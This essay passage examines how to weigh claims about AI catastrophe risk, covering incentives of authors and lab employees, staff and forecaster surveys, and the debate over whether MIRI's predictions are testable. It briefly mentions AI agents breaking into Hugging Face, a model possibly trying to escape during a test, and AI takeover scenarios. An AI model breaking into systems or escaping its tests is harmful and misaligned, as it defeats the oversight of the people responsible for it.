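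Publishing a book about a position makes the position harder to change. Soares and Yudkowsky called theirs *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and if new evidence persuaded them that the chance of everyone dying was 40%, they would have to contradict their own title. They probably believe the title, but they are likely to be slower than other people to notice evidence against it.

A reputation for bluntness can also distort what a person says. In Morris's model, an honest adviser plays down the danger to avoid looking like a zealot. An adviser admired for never softening has the opposite incentive, because his followers may take any reassuring statement as a sign that the labs have won him over. If he cares enough about keeping those followers, he will warn of danger whatever the evidence, and listeners will learn nothing from his warnings.

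These incentives also act on people who are not worried about AI. A commentator whose readers enjoy hearing that the doomsayers are fools has a reason not to admit that one of them was right. The free outsider in the earlier numerical example was informative because their alarms depended on the evidence. Listeners can check whether a speaker's claims depend on the evidence by looking for times when the speaker told supporters something they did not want to hear.

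### Silenced, or just unconvinced?

Outspoken groups often say that their tone differs from the labs' because lab employees are afraid to speak. Some campaigners for a halt have written that they meet many people who admit to hiding their real views to keep their influence. Employees do face limits on what they can say. But people also choose employers who share their views, which could produce much the same difference in tone even if no one were afraid.

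Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think AI is very dangerous and half think the danger is manageable. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second join labs, the labs employ 500 researchers, 400 of whom sincerely think the danger is manageable. Of the 500 who stay outside, 400 think AI is very dangerous. Someone comparing the researchers inside the labs with those outside might wrongly conclude that the labs had silenced hundreds of people.

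Fear of AI also draws people into labs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of their former allies now see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

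People who share a fear of AI seem to have a real disagreement about how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, explained that people's opinion of the company depends on their answer. If careful engineering and good intentions are enough, Anthropic looks like the best place to work. If the problem is much harder, Anthropic is helping to build something it can't control. An employee who believes the first and a protester who believes the second can both be completely candid.

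Surveying people in private about how dangerous they think AI is could show whether those who stay quiet are afraid to speak out or disagree with those who do. The available surveys do this only in part.

McLean came closest to asking the right questions. He asked his interviewees about catastrophe directly and wanted them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality. Three interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. The answers are good evidence of real disagreement among people who all took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Because McLean quoted many of them by name, the interviews are weak evidence of what they believed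 privately. The answers are also almost three years old.

Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2026. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

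These answers suggest that Anthropic's public forecasts of rapid progress are more than advertising, since its employees seem to believe them. But only about a quarter of employees answered, many of them presumably own shares, and people who expect slow progress are less likely to work there. The main findings concern AI's abilities and its effects on work, so they don't show whether employees privately think AI could kill everyone.

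The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls outside experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In the spring of 2026 it asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. The experts' date is the year Yudkowsky had ridiculed, but the milestones differ, and the panel answered before the summer's break-ins and the autumn's advances in mathematics.

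A few weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups about AI's dangers. Both thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Serious concern therefore extends beyond activists and people selling AI. But a disaster can fall far short of extinction, so this result doesn't support the highest estimates.

Surveys by the Pew Research Center also suggest sincere disagreement. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that AI experts were far more optimistic than the public. Many experts who don't warn about AI probably aren't worried about it. None of these surveys compares what the same people say in public and in private, so they can't measure the amount of suppression. But they make it unlikely that suppression explains the whole difference.

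### Does MIRI have a record to check?

If employers and audiences both distort what people believe, a record of correct predictions would be the best guide to who reasons well. Critics say that MIRI, which is more confident of disaster than almost anyone, doesn't have such a record.

The argument began when MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024. One critic argued that a theory strong enough to predict human extinction should also predict something surprising that people could check beforehand. Another said Yudkowsky had wrongly expected a small team to write a self-improving program, mocked the neural networks that now dominate AI, and underrated the importance of computing power. Alex Turner, one of McLean's interviewees, made a related criticism that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misunderstand what people ask for.

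Yudkowsky answered the first complaint by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. His defenders gave two examples. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. A chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but can be certain of losing to it.

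The examples show that the principle is sometimes true, but they work because people have already tested the theory behind them. Physicists have measured decay in countless atoms, and Stockfish has won countless games. Everyone also knows that Stockfish is trying to win, whereas MIRI and its critics disagree about what a superintelligence would try to do. The critic accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but disputed that this made doom nearly certain.

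A defender also compared the dispute to climate science, which can project the climate of 2100 without predicting the weather two months from now. Another participant replied that a climate model for 2100 also gives projections for 2040 and 2070. By that standard, MIRI doesn't have to predict every new AI model, but it should be able to name some things that are more likely if it is right.

Probability theory supports this demand. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 80% and thinks there is an even chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 95%. If that evidence doesn't appear, the estimate has to fall to 65%, because the average of the two possible future estimates must equal today's. So anyone who can describe evidence that would make them more worried can also describe what would make them less worried. The exception is confidence gained by reasoning alone, as when a mathematician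 proves a theorem. Some of MIRI's confidence may come from arguments of that kind, which critics can examine but can't score as forecasts.

Kokotajlo, whose views are similar to MIRI's but less extreme, thought the critics were misusing falsifiability. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful one predict the same events until superintelligence arrives, neither is easier to test. This is a fair point, and it limits what we can conclude from the events of 2026. AI agents breaking into Hugging Face fits MIRI's fears, but it also fits a 10% estimate of the risk. One of MIRI's sympathizers did predict that nobody would soon have a clear theory of alignment. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence fits that prediction, though plenty of less pessimistic people would have predicted the same.

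The critic did not make this complaint about Kokotajlo, who had published detailed predictions about the next several years. His research group now updates a public forecasting model as evidence comes in. Someone alarmed about AI can evidently build a record that others can check, even if the final prediction can't be tested until it is too late.

In the same discussion, another reader argued that nobody could reasonably be more than 99% sure of something so theoretical, and that MIRI would harm its credibility by sounding that sure. The reader wanted MIRI to stress that experts are deeply divided, which is already a good reason not to build superintelligence. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that it would be dishonest to say "we're really not sure" if you are sure. The reader later admitted to probably exaggerating how certain MIRI sounded. The employee was right about candor,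 but that doesn't answer the reader's objection to being so confident in the first place.

### Weighing a particular speaker

Listeners can ask what a speaker has seen, what they gain by speaking, how their earlier predictions turned out, and what they are free to say.

| Speaker | Access | Direction of incentives | Track record | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety researcher | Unreleased models and internal tests | Toward trusting the employer's methods | Published experiments | Opinions, but rarely the evidence |
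| METR | Whatever the lab shows it | Toward staying welcome at labs | Measurements that others can compare with later models | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
| MIRI | Mostly public evidence | Toward never softening | Long, with few forecasts that both sides accept as tests | High |
| Kokotajlo's research group | Public evidence and past experience at OpenAI | Toward urgency and attention | Dated forecasts | High |
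| Newsletter writer | Public evidence and tips | Toward what subscribers enjoy | Open to anyone who reads the archive | High |

How much inside access matters depends on the claim. If the question is whether a model tried to escape during a test last month, the people who ran the test know far more than anyone else, and an outsider who is free to speak can add little until the testers publish their results. Access helps much less with the question of whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. Listeners then have to rely more on the quality of the speaker's argument and the accuracy of their earlier forecasts.

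Hubinger made both kinds of claim in September. He was very well placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his admission that it did not should carry a lot of weight. His job helps him less in estimating the chance that AI kills everyone, and a well-informed outsider with a good forecasting record might deserve as much attention on that question.
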